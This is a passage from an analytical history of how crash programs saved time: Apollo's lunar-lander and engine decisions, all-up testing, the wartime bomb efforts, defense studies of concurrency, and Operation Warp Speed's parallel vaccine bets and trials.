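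That September, Wiesner interrupted von Braun to disagree with him in front of Kennedy and reporters. On October 24, NASA's administrator, James Webb, wrote that he would award the lander contract unless Wiesner wanted to take the dispute to the president. Apollo Explorer recounts that Kennedy was busy with the Cuban missile crisis and Wiesner dropped the dispute. In early November, NASA chose Grumman, a New York aircraft company, to build the lander.

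### What the wait held up

NASA took more than 13 months to choose a plan and another four to choose Grumman. Work continued on parts that did not depend on the decision, including the big rocket engines, the command module and the guidance system. North American designed the service module, which carried the main engine and supplies, to suit either kind of rendezvous, but keeping both options open added weight and complexity. Von Braun warned that the schedule was already slipping. Planners could not settle the contract for the rocket's third stage, for example, because the program might need it at least a year earlier for rendezvous tests.

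The wait for a decision delayed the lander most, because Grumman could not start designing it until January 1963. The lander was still behind schedule in December 1968, when Apollo 8 flew around the Moon without one, partly because the first lander fit for a crew was not ready. An earlier decision might therefore have brought the landing forward by some months.

If NASA had decided in mid-1961, it would probably have chosen Nova or Earth-orbit rendezvous. Choosing Earth-orbit rendezvous then would have avoided up to a year of waiting but, by NASA's estimates, lost six to ten months later, roughly offsetting the time saved. Choosing Nova would probably have been much worse.

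The comparison was also cheap. Shea estimated that more than 700 scientists and engineers had spent a million hours on it. At a generous $20 an hour, that is $20 million, or about 0.2% of the cost of the plan NASA chose. The comparison cost so little because engineers could calculate many of the differences between the plans, such as how much weight each rocket had to lift, though they could not calculate whether a new engine would burn smoothly.

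### Two companies for the descent engine

The lander's descent engine had to slow the craft from orbital speed and then let it hover while the pilot looked for a safe place to land. That meant throttling down to about a tenth of full thrust, which no engine on a crewed spacecraft had done.

Elverum, who worked on the engine as chief engineer at Space Technology Laboratories (STL), explains in *TRW* why this was hard. In an ordinary engine, pressure forces the propellants into the combustion chamber through holes of fixed size. The pressure drop across the holes varies with the square of the flow, so cutting the flow to a tenth cuts the pressure drop to a hundredth. A drop of 300 pounds per square inch would become 3, too little to spray and mix the propellants properly.

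Rocketdyne, which won the original contract, planned to reduce the thrust by mixing helium into the propellants. NASA's Houston center thought the idea plausible but unproven and told Grumman to fund a second engine using another method. Grumman held a bidders' conference in March 1963 and picked STL in May for an $18.7 million contract. In STL's design, a sliding sleeve narrowed the openings as valves reduced the flow, so the propellants kept spraying hard.

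STL was a systems engineering company with little reputation for building engines. To win the work, it had to set off small bombs inside a running engine and show that the disturbance would die out. Its engineers had only just mounted the full-width test chamber when NASA and Grumman arrived one Saturday to watch, so the first firing was also the demonstration. The chamber pressure more than doubled, then settled within about ten milliseconds.

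NASA's planners expected that "one or the other would stub his toe real quick", as one of them later put it. Neither did. In December 1964 a panel of experts visited both companies and found their progress almost identical. Grumman chose Rocketdyne on January 5, 1965, but a Houston review board overruled it 13 days later. The board thought STL could give the engine more of its attention, while Rocketdyne was having trouble with small engines for Gemini, NASA's two-man spacecraft, according to Apollo Explorer. (Elverum dates NASA's decision to December.)

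The second contract probably saved little time, since Rocketdyne seemed likely to finish just as soon. But it protected NASA for a year and a half against the failure of either method, and it let the board move work away from an overloaded company. STL delivered its first flight engine in August 1966, well before the lander was ready to fly.

### The ascent engine's late backup

NASA had not funded a rival for the ascent engine, which would lift the astronauts off the Moon. Bell Aerosystems was building it for an initial $11.2 million, drawing on experience with an Air Force rocket. The engine had fixed thrust, could not swivel and was the simplest of Apollo's three main spacecraft engines. But the crew had no other way to leave the Moon if it failed.

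About a year into the work, Houston found that Bell was testing its engine to standards meant for uncrewed rockets. In stricter tests, a bomb in the chamber set off combustion instability, in which pressure waves and burning reinforce each other. The engine did not return to stable burning, and the vibration damaged it.

Bell kept changing its injector, the part that sprays propellants into the chamber, but the instability kept returning. In 1967 NASA hired Rocketdyne to develop another injector, and in 1968 it chose Rocketdyne's for the crewed landers. McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, counts more than 1,300 test firings by the two companies. The new injector fitted Bell's engine, so NASA could replace that part without developing a new engine. In his talk on the engine, Rocketdyne's Tim Harmon credits close teamwork with Grumman and NASA (Harmon, in *Rocketdyne*).

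NASA had thus funded a backup for the engine that looked hardest, but the simpler one ran into trouble. If work on the second injector had started when the bomb tests first failed, around 1964, the solution could have come as much as two or three years earlier. But NASA could not sensibly have duplicated every part that gave trouble. When the lander's small steering engines began exploding at ignition in 1964, Grumman asked for a second supplier and NASA's Houston center refused. The original supplier, Marquardt, fixed the problem by adding a small chamber where combustion could begin.

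### Curing the F-1

All the Moon plans depended on the F-1, a Rocketdyne engine with 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The C-5 needed five and Nova eight. If the F-1 had failed, having several plans would not have helped. Houbolt's letter had suggested developing large solid-fuel or liquid-fuel boosters as alternatives for the first stage, but the Saturn V never had a backup first-stage engine.

In June 1962, two weeks before NASA announced its plan, combustion instability destroyed an F-1 engine on the test stand. In this kind of failure, pressure waves inside the chamber could wreck the engine in a fraction of a second. Rocketdyne and Marshall formed a team that changed the pattern of injector holes and tried different baffles, metal walls that divide the injector's face and break up the waves.

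The team could design several injectors at once, but theory could not predict which would work, and small models did not reliably behave like the full-size engine. Engineers therefore had to fire each candidate, examine the damage and decide what to change next. They exploded small bombs in the chamber to trigger instability instead of waiting for it to begin by chance. The work took about 2,000 full-scale firings. By early 1965 the engineers had an injector that could damp a disturbance in about a tenth of a second, and NASA qualified the engine for crewed flight in September 1966.

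More test stands might have shortened work on the F-1 engine somewhat, but a second company would have needed its own long series of test firings. The F-1 probably did not determine the landing date, because the rocket's second stage and the spacecraft were ready later.

### The fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire in an Apollo command module killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, and the crew could not open it.

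Investigators had to find the likely causes before engineers could settle the changes. North American then replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and built a hatch that opened outward in seconds. NASA switched the cabin atmosphere on the launch pad to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The first crewed Apollo flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968.

A rival command module might not have prevented the delay. NASA had specified the pure-oxygen cabin, already used in Mercury and Gemini, so another company's design would probably have shared the danger. The fire probably delayed the Moon landing by much less than 20 months, since the Saturn V did not fly until November 1967 and the lander was also late.

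### Flying all the stages at once

Before 1963 NASA planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time. The first flights would carry dummy upper stages filled with ballast, and later flights would replace them with working ones. The smaller Saturn I followed this pattern, making four flights with dummy upper stages before its second stage flew in January 1964.

George Mueller took charge of NASA's crewed spaceflight in September 1963. He was one of several missile managers who brought Air Force methods to the agency. That fall he ordered all-up testing, in which even the first launch uses all live stages and carries a spacecraft. This is a form of concurrency, since engineers begin flight-testing the upper stages before they have flight-tested the first one. Von Braun at first thought all-up testing sounded reckless.

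Under the old method, a successful first flight proves only one stage. Suppose each of three stages works 90% of the time, and engineers repeat each step until it succeeds. Testing one stage, then two together and then all three takes an average of 1.11 + 1.23 + 1.37, or about 3.7 flights. All-up testing skips to the last step and takes an average of 1.37 flights, saving about 2.3. But an early failure of the first stage destroys expensive upper stages before engineers can learn anything about them.

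Apollo 4, the first Saturn V flight, worked almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage would not restart. Engineers used ground tests to trace the engine failures, and NASA put a crew on the third Saturn V, Apollo 8, without another trial flight. The sixth Saturn V carried Apollo 11 to the Moon in July 1969.

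Adding one stage at a time would have required at least two more launches. The first two Saturn Vs flew five months apart, and by 1969 the interval was about two months. Two extra flights would have taken between four and ten months, moving the landing to between November 1969 and May 1970. All-up testing may have saved less time than this, because the first stage reached Florida in September 1966, four months before the second, and NASA could have tested it with dummy upper stages while waiting. Von Braun later wrote that without all-up testing the landing could not have happened as early as 1969. If he was right, NASA would have missed Kennedy's deadline without Mueller's decision.

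## Measuring the time saved: rival programs and later defense studies

The estimate that all-up testing saved Apollo four to ten months comes from adding two hypothetical launches to the real timetable. Any estimate of time saved needs a stand-in of some kind, because nobody has rerun a crash program with one method removed. Ordinary programs are a poor comparison because they had less money and lower priority. Researchers have to use something else, such as an old schedule, a losing route, a foreign program or an average over many programs.

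### Old schedules and losing routes

The easiest way to measure the time saved is to compare a program with its own earlier schedule. Atlas beat its 1953 plan by about six years, but that figure includes the effect of the lighter warhead and everything else that changed afterward. The measure also depends on how realistic the old schedule was. Thor missed its own overoptimistic schedule, although it reached the launch pad far faster than any other Air Force missile.

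If a program completes two routes, their finishing dates give another estimate of the time saved. A manager who had picked one route at random would, on average, have finished halfway between those dates. By this measure, the second route to the atomic bomb saved about a day and a half, because the two bombs were ready about three days apart. The second submarine reactor saved about a year. Titan took roughly 14 months longer to develop than Atlas, so having both saved about seven months.

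These figures are probably too high, because managers would not choose a single route at random. If Rickover had kept only one reactor, he would presumably have kept the one that was ahead. Managers also cancel many routes before they finish, so nobody knows when the wartime centrifuge or the Navy's closed-cycle submarine engine would have been ready. As a result, there is least evidence about whether cancellations were right in the programs that canceled routes most aggressively.

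### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb used plutonium, and the country did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium to make a uranium bomb. Soviet engineers were also working on uranium separation, but only the plutonium route affected the date of the test.

The American bomb took 34 months from Groves's appointment to the Trinity test. The start of a comparable Soviet effort is harder to date. Ord reports that the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 and that the government expanded it immediately after Hiroshima. The Soviet bomb took 48 months from that expansion, 14 more than the American one. Historians often credit stolen designs with saving the Soviets one to two years. Without those designs, the gap might have been 26 to 38 months.

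Parallel routes do not explain the gap between the American and Soviet plutonium bombs, because the American bomb used nothing from the uranium separation plants. A Soviet shortage of uranium ore explains some of it. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet program, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

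The two-year estimate for spying is a counterfactual that Ord takes from the historian Richard Rhodes. Rhodes bases it mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. This gave them 29 months' warning, but a program with 50 people could not have made full use of it. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb, which may have helped more because the program was by then growing fast. The US government's public report on the bomb, released that August, had left implosion out.

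Spying gave the Soviets some of what the Americans had learned by trying several approaches. Before 1943, Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons, and they had concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. Intelligence from the West showed that natural uranium would do, and the physicists then worked out almost at once that the uranium should sit in separate lumps. Hiroshima later showed that a bomb could work. A country with this information had much less need for parallel routes, so the Soviet success with plutonium does not show that the Americans could safely have chosen one route in 1942.

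The dates for other countries are even less useful for this purpose, because they depend heavily on when each government committed to building a bomb and how much it could spend. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

### Could Germany have built one?

German scientists had discovered fission, and fear of a German bomb was the main reason the Americans hurried. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) asked whether Germany could have had several bombs before the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. They compared the recorded costs and dates of the Manhattan Project with what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket, its largest weapons project at the time.

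They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, because Oak Ridge cost about three times as much as the V-2. Hanford cost only about half as much as the V-2, so a few plutonium bombs were just conceivable, but only if a well-organized program had begun by about mid-1940. Even then, they think success was very unlikely.

Germany had far less material than it needed to make plutonium for a bomb. It produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the war, while the trial reactor at Oak Ridge alone held about 100,000. German physicists had chosen heavy water to slow the neutrons, and production of it peaked at 180 kilograms a month. At that rate, Germany would have needed almost three years to make the roughly 6,300 kilograms used in an American heavy-water reactor of 1944. That reactor ran at only 300 kilowatts. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for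 each megawatt, so this one would have needed more than 70 years to make enough for one bomb.

Cost is a weaker argument against a German uranium bomb than it looks. Oak Ridge was expensive partly because the Americans built several kinds of separation plant there. The electromagnetic plant alone cost little more than Hanford. Popp and colleagues also stress how much electricity that plant used, but by their own figures it was only about 1% of German output in 1943. Copying just one of the American plants would have cost Germany far less than all of Oak Ridge, but without the partly enriched uranium that the other plants supplied, Germany would have had no realistic chance of finishing by 1944.

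Germany is a poor example of what happens to a program with too few routes, because there was no uranium for a second type of reactor. Its physicists did reject graphite as a way to slow neutrons, which left them dependent on heavy water from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks they rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, but Popp and colleagues, citing newer research, say the measurement was correct for the impure graphite that Germany had.

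Germany never started a bomb program. According to Popp and colleagues, nobody there had worked out how a bomb would function, so officials had no basis for deciding to build one. The German case therefore provides no finishing date for a single-route program. It does suggest that parallel routes are a strategy for countries with resources to spare. The United States could pay for both Hanford and Oak Ridge, while Germany would have struggled to pay for either.

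### What the defense statistics measure

American weapons programs since the 1950s provide many more cases, and the Pentagon has repeatedly changed its mind about what they show. In 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, reviewed the previous decade and decided that "program after program was in trouble from a common fault", which was starting production before engineers had finished development. He introduced a policy of "fly before buy". In 1977 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, looked at 62 programs going back to 1940. It found no correlation between this overlap, known as concurrency, and whether a program met its goals for cost, schedule and performance, and it recommended overlapping the work again. Unlike Packard, who had been looking for the cause of known failures, the board also counted programs that had gone well. But it did not publish detailed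 data, so nobody could check its result.

Glass studied the question again for Congress in 1988, using 14 weapons that had entered full-scale development in the 1970s. He measured concurrency by the timing of operational testing, in which troops try out a weapon under realistic conditions. A program scored 100% if the whole first round of testing was scheduled for after officials approved production, and zero if it was all scheduled for before. He expressed each delay as a percentage of the time originally planned between the start of full-scale development and entry into service.

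| Programs | Average concurrency | Average delay | Final unit cost as a share of the original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with high concurrency | 79% | 49% | 288% |
| 5 with medium concurrency | 45% | 71% | 233% |
| 5 with low concurrency | 15% | 59% | 193% |

Individual programs varied widely around the averages. The Copperhead artillery shell, with high concurrency, was 41 months late, a delay of 84%. But the CH-53 helicopter had no concurrency and a delay of 139%, while the UH-60 helicopter, at 50% concurrency, was almost on time.

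Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delay, which is close to zero. Recalculating it from his published table gives −0.12, meaning that the more concurrent programs slipped slightly less. With only 14 programs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.4. The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was larger, at 0.38, but if the two were unrelated, a sample of 14 programs would still show a correlation at least that strong nearly one time in five.

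*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a later study for the US Navy, measured overlap by funding instead of testing. It calculated how much of each program's development funding fell in the same years as its production funding. The study covered 28 programs and adjusted their costs for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered. It looked for a simple penalty for overlap and for an ideal amount between too much and too little, and found neither. In one comparison, the programs that had planned little overlap did worse.

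Their measure is rough, because development money spent during production may go toward a later version of the weapon, in which case the overlap carries little risk. They also left out canceled programs, as Glass did, so neither sample would include the Army's abandoned DIVAD gun. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge that this omission could bias the results in favor of concurrency.

The F-35 fighter began formal operational testing in December 2018, more than ten years after production started, so it would score 100% on Glass's scale. The program office once considered leaving early aircraft without their upgrades. This would have kept the repair bill down but left the military with less capable aircraft, a loss that a study of cost growth would not have measured.

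Cost is a poor measure of time saved or lost. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, a RAND study by Drezner and Smith (1990), found no strong association between a program's planned length and how well it kept to its schedule, and it found no relationship between cost growth and delay. So even if concurrency did raise costs, that would not show whether it also lost time.

### Late against the plan, early against the alternative

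All these studies compare programs with their own plans, so they do not measure how much time concurrency saves. Suppose a concurrent program has a 60-month schedule and overruns it by 50%, finishing after 90 months. Without concurrency, the same program would have had an 80-month schedule and overrun it by 20%, finishing after 96 months. The concurrent program overruns its schedule by more but finishes six months sooner.

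This makes the weak correlation with delay more favorable to concurrency than it first seems. If concurrent programs start with shorter plans and overrun by about the same percentage as others, they still save most of the time they planned to save. Drezner and Smith's finding that short plans can succeed also supports this reading. However, none of these studies can rule out the possibility that officials choose concurrency mainly for weapons that look easy to develop, which would have had shorter plans and fewer delays anyway.

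Glass suggested that for important programs with a lot of overlap, Congress could ask the Pentagon for a second plan with little or none, and have it update that plan as engineers learned more about the weapon. Congress had set a precedent by requiring two cost estimates when the Pentagon wanted to sign multiyear contracts. The second plan would take a lot of work, and officials who wanted overlap would have a reason to make it look slow.

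The Navy's ship designers preferred a sequential plan for *Nautilus* to Rickover's concurrent one, and their plan provides an approximate baseline for measuring the time saved. The resulting estimate is better than most because the designers had no wish to make concurrency look good and drew up their plan before anyone knew the outcome.

### The missing figures for parallel routes

None of this statistical work measures the value of parallel routes. Glass's only mention of developing a main technology and a backup at the same time is in a footnote, as a narrower meaning of "concurrency" that he did not use. His concurrency percentage doesn't show how many designs a program began with, so a program with 100% concurrency might have had only one.

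A similar study of parallel routes would have to account for how managers choose them. Managers tend to pay for a backup when they expect trouble, as NASA did with the lunar lander's descent engine. Programs with backups could therefore finish later on average than programs without them, even if every backup saved time. A fair study would compare programs that looked equally hard at the start, which requires a record of what managers thought before they knew the outcome.

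The time saved by a contest between prototypes is hard to measure even when both designs reach service. Under Packard's policy, the Air Force had two companies build and fly rival lightweight fighters, and in 1975 it chose the one that became the F-16. Unusually, the loser also reached service, because the Navy had it developed into the F/A-18. The F-16 became operational in 1980 and the F/A-18 about two years later, in 1983. That gap does not measure what the contest saved, because the Navy's version started full development later and needed a larger, stronger airframe to land on aircraft carriers.

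## Operation Warp Speed: six vaccines and factories built before the results, 2020–2021

The effect of Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, is easier to measure than that of the fighter contest because one of its six vaccines offers a partial comparison. The US government paid most of the development costs of the other five, but Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed theirs without US development money. Theirs was also the first vaccine that US regulators authorized, so the program may have done little to speed up the first dose, though it could still have helped the country reach 100 million doses sooner.

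The Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Department announced the program on May 15, 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former research chief at the drug company GSK, led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna ran operations.

### Two vaccines on each platform

A vaccine platform is a production method that developers can adapt to a new virus, mainly by changing the protein that the immune system learns to recognize. For COVID-19 they used the spike protein, which helps the virus enter cells. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the three platforms the program supported. An mRNA vaccine uses tiny particles of fat to deliver genetic instructions that cells follow to make the spike protein. A viral-vector vaccine delivers the instructions inside an altered virus that cannot reproduce. A protein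 vaccine contains spike protein made in a factory, usually with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. According to GAO, only the protein platform had already produced licensed vaccines.

De Notaristefani (2022), who led the program's manufacturing, recalls in *Operation Warp Speed* that some advisers wanted to support as many vaccines as possible, while others feared spreading the staff too thin. The program settled on two vaccines per platform. Candidates had to be ready to start large trials between July and November 2020, and their makers had to show they could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

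| Company | Platform | First production award ($ billion) | Large US trial began | US authorization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 1.95 | July 2020 | December 11, 2020 | Largest US supplier |
| Moderna | mRNA | 1.2 | July 2020 | December 18, 2020 | Second-largest US supplier |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 1.0 | September 2020 | February 27, 2021 | Restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
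| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 1.2 | August 2020 | None | Widely used abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | December 2020 | July 2022 | Late, after manufacturing trouble |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | 1.8 | May 2021 | None | First version too weak in older adults |

Each award was for 100 million doses and did not include separate development funding. By March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

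The original plan included a fourth platform, a weakened virus that can still reproduce in the body. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, told the Senate that the plan had been to have two candidates on each of the four platforms. None of the final six vaccines used the fourth. The drug company Merck was developing two that did, but it dropped both in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses in early trials. It then agreed to help make Janssen's vaccine.

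### What the extra candidates were worth

Two vaccines on the same platform may fail for the same reason. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, a preliminary draft by D'Souza and Snyder, describes economists' model of 20 leading vaccine candidates. The four most promising each had a 29% chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.71⁴, or 75%. But three of the four used killed virus and might all fail together, which lowered the chance to 63%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance of success.

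Some economists wanted the government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. In the model, each of the last candidates added less than half a percentage point to the chance of success. D'Souza and Snyder think even that could be worth billions of dollars, given the cost of the pandemic. Their argument leaves out the limited supply of trained staff, filters and factory space, which weaker candidates would have taken from stronger ones.

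A cautious manager who could back only one platform might well have chosen protein, and Sanofi, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, would have been a natural partner. If the protein vaccines had still taken as long as they did, the country would have waited until at least July 2022 for a vaccine, 19 months longer than it did. The wait would probably have been shorter, because the protein companies would have had more money and help. Choosing Moderna alone would have delayed the first vaccine by only a week.

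### Paying for attempts or for results

The government agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose, but only after authorization and delivery. It promised Moderna $12.25 a dose and paid in installments as the company reached production milestones, whether or not regulators had authorized the vaccine. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if it won authorization by the end of January 2021, which it did.

D'Souza and Snyder use an example to explain why a buyer might pay companies' costs up front. Suppose five companies have chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and each must spend $1 billion to try. If the buyer pays only for success, it has to offer $10 billion to attract the company with a 10% chance. If every successful company receives that same price, the expected bill is $15 billion, because an average of 1.5 companies would succeed. Paying all five companies' costs directly would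 take $5 billion.

Companies whose costs are paid directly have less reason to hurry and may exaggerate their expenses. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) recommend that a buyer in a hurry fund factories directly and carry most of the risk of failure, but keep some reward for speed. Moderna's contract roughly fits that advice.

### Where the speed came from

Some of the most valuable work took place before the pandemic. Researchers had studied the spike proteins of earlier coronaviruses, and others had spent decades on mRNA. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence on about January 10, 2020. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine design on January 13, and the first volunteer received a dose by March 16, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The government announced Warp Speed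 two months later. The earlier research, which no amount of spending in 2020 could have replaced, may have saved years.

Overlapping the trial phases saved some months. Companies normally test a vaccine's safety in a small group, then study the results at length before moving to larger groups. One company told GAO that it took three weeks to review its mid-stage results and start preparing the final trial, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had begun a final-stage trial by January 2021 started it before finishing its first-stage trial. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on safety data from other vaccines made on the same platform.

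Perna compared the COVID-19 vaccines with those developed during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which took 12 months to get from first human trials to large ones. The COVID-19 vaccines took about four months. The eight-month difference is only a rough measure of the time saved, because the trials took place under very different conditions. Pfizer also overlapped its trial phases, so overlapping them did not depend on Warp Speed's development money, although federal regulators had to allow it.

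At-risk production probably saved about as much time. Moderna's vaccine was authorized seven months after the program began. If the company had waited for authorization before preparing its factories, and then taken another seven months, the first doses would have arrived in July 2021. The delay would probably have been shorter, because even a cautious company would have started when the trial results came out in November. Pfizer took the same risk with its own money.

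Ahuja and colleagues estimated that getting Warp Speed's capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States, as reported by D'Souza and Snyder. At that rate, an $18 billion program would repay its cost by bringing capacity forward by about four days. The three months are an assumption, however, and the model does not measure how much time the program actually saved.

### The first dose

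Slaoui has said that "90%" of the program's contribution to Pfizer was creating the financial incentive to take the risk. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), he says that Pfizer carried all the financial and technical risk, while the government also helped it obtain supplies and plan distribution.

Pfizer signed its US contract in July 2020, the same month its large trial began. By then it had designed and tested the vaccine and planned the trial. Britain also ordered doses that month, and the German government later gave BioNTech a large grant. Britain began giving people the Pfizer vaccine on December 8, six days before the United States. The US contract may have encouraged Pfizer to build more capacity, but Warp Speed probably brought the first American dose forward by no more than a few weeks.

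For the first dose, the program was mostly insurance, since Moderna's vaccine would have been ready a week later if Pfizer's had failed. Without the program, Moderna might have been much further behind, because it was a small company that had never sold a product. Slaoui says the government took on 80% or 100% of the financial risk for the five companies other than Pfizer. It also supplied trial sites through an NIH network and helped Moderna buy raw materials and import machinery.

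### The hundred-millionth dose

The program had a larger effect on the number of doses. GAO's figures imply that the government had distributed about 96 million doses by February 27, 2021, so it passed 100 million around March 1. Over the next four weeks it distributed an average of 11.0 million doses a week from Pfizer, 8.9 million from Moderna and 1.2 million from Janssen, which made Pfizer's share 52%. If Pfizer's share had been the same since December, the company alone would have reached 100 million doses around the end of March, a month later than the three companies together.

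The gap grew with time. The three companies together reached 200 million doses in early April, while Pfizer expected to deliver its own 200-millionth at the end of May. With Pfizer's vaccine alone, the country would have reached that total almost two months later.

Both estimates assume that Pfizer would have supplied the same amount on its own. It might have supplied more, because it would have faced less competition for materials and the government would have had a stronger reason to order extra doses. In 2020 the government passed up additional Pfizer doses, which then went to other countries, according to Pink Sheet's *Trump Warns That US May Use Defense Production Act*. But Pfizer might have supplied less without federal help getting equipment. Moderna would presumably have made some vaccine even without Warp Speed, so the month or two is closer to the value of having the other vaccines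 than to the value of the program.

A month or two mattered a great deal that winter. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* estimated with a model that vaccinating at half the actual pace would have led to about 77,000 more American deaths by the end of June 2021. That figure roughly approximates the effect of losing about half the vaccine supply, but it is probably too high because by late spring many places had more vaccine than people who wanted it.

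D'Souza and Snyder cite a much larger benefit of 140,000 lives saved within six months by vaccines the program funded. That figure compares vaccination with no vaccination, so it includes lives saved by doses that Pfizer would have made without Warp Speed.

### Waiting for supplies and staff

When Slaoui joined the program, he predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls about ten times too high. De Notaristefani puts the actual number at about 30 million shipped or ready to ship. He writes that manufacturing was "squarely on the critical path" during the fall. Factories had to test their equipment, make trial batches and then prove they could produce the vaccine consistently, which left little time to stockpile doses before authorization.

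Output then rose quickly, from an average of 8 million doses a week before mid-February to 24 million a week after February 22. Slow administration, as well as supply, limited vaccinations. According to Slaoui, states in mid-January were giving a third to a half as many injections as the program had planned.

Materials were scarce because vaccine makers worldwide needed them at once. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week. The government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to move its vaccine orders to the front of suppliers' queues. But all six vaccines received this priority, so it could do little to get one its materials before another. It also delayed other customers' orders, and Janssen warned that it could cause shortages of other lifesaving medicines.

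Economists disagree somewhat about how much these priority orders achieved. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, credits Warp Speed's early priority contracts with producing hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021. But Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem*, think the contracts may have helped companies get only a limited number of inputs. A priority order gets inputs to one buyer sooner but doesn't increase the total supply, at least until suppliers expand.

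Pfizer made its US doses in its own plants, but the other companies depended on contractors. Each had to teach another firm's workers its process and then check that their product matched the original. De Notaristefani says that hiring and training were the hardest steps to speed up. Production managers needed experience, which the government could not supply as quickly as it could fly in a missing machine.

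### The contamination at Emergent

The program sought enough manufacturing capacity for each vaccine to supply the whole country. It could not find enough factories, so two of the five plants making the viral-vector and protein vaccines each had to make two. One was Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant, which made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. The plant was so short of staff that military personnel were filling in as quality inspectors in March 2021.

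That month, tests showed that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of Janssen's large enough for up to 15 million doses. None of it reached the public. The government moved AstraZeneca's production out of the plant, and regulators halted work there for months. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that material Emergent had made for nearly 400 million doses had to be destroyed.

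The two viral-vector vaccines came from different developers, but they shared a platform and a factory, and doctors later linked both to a similar rare clotting disorder. This made them less useful as backups for each other. Janssen was due to deliver 87 million doses by the end of May but fell far short. The country could do without the missing doses because the mRNA vaccines came from other factories and had no such clotting problem.

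### The retreat from mRNA

The government has since tried to repeat parts of Warp Speed, but it has also cut support for mRNA, the technology used in the program's first two vaccines. In 2023 it started Project NextGen, a $5 billion program for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a program for vaccines made from whole killed viruses and canceled an award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. That August, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the government would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

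Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airways. Their protection against catching COVID-19 did fade as the virus changed, though protection against severe illness lasted longer. Killed-virus vaccines could be useful in a portfolio because they may work where mRNA vaccines fail. But their makers have to grow the virus first, and GAO found that avoiding this step helped all three Warp Speed platforms move quickly.

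In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed its decision about a week later. Companies that have seen the government cancel contracts and reverse decisions may be less willing to build factories based on its promise to buy their products. In the next pandemic, the government might have to pay more of the cost up front.

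## Why the large vaccine trials could not be hurried much, 2020

By overlapping the early trial phases, developers took COVID-19 vaccines from first human injections to large trials in about four months. Pfizer and Moderna then needed roughly another four and a half months to reach authorization. Funders could pay to build factories before the results came in, but extra money did much less to shorten the large trials, because researchers had to wait for participants to fall ill and for any side effects to appear.

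### Counting infections

A Phase 3 efficacy trial tests whether a vaccine prevents illness in ordinary life. Researchers assign tens of thousands of volunteers at random to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, usually salt water, without telling them which. The volunteers go about their lives, and anyone with symptoms takes a test. If the two groups are the same size,

efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group)/(cases in the placebo group).

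The main analysis of a vaccine trial takes place after a set number of cases, not on a set date, because the precision of the result depends mostly on how many people fall ill. Suppose a vaccine prevents 60% of cases. With 30 cases in total, the plausible range for its efficacy would be about 20% to 85%. With 150 cases, it would be about 45% to 73%. According to Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted an estimate of at least 50% and a lower limit above 30%. In this example, 150 cases would be enough to meet that standard, but 30 would not.

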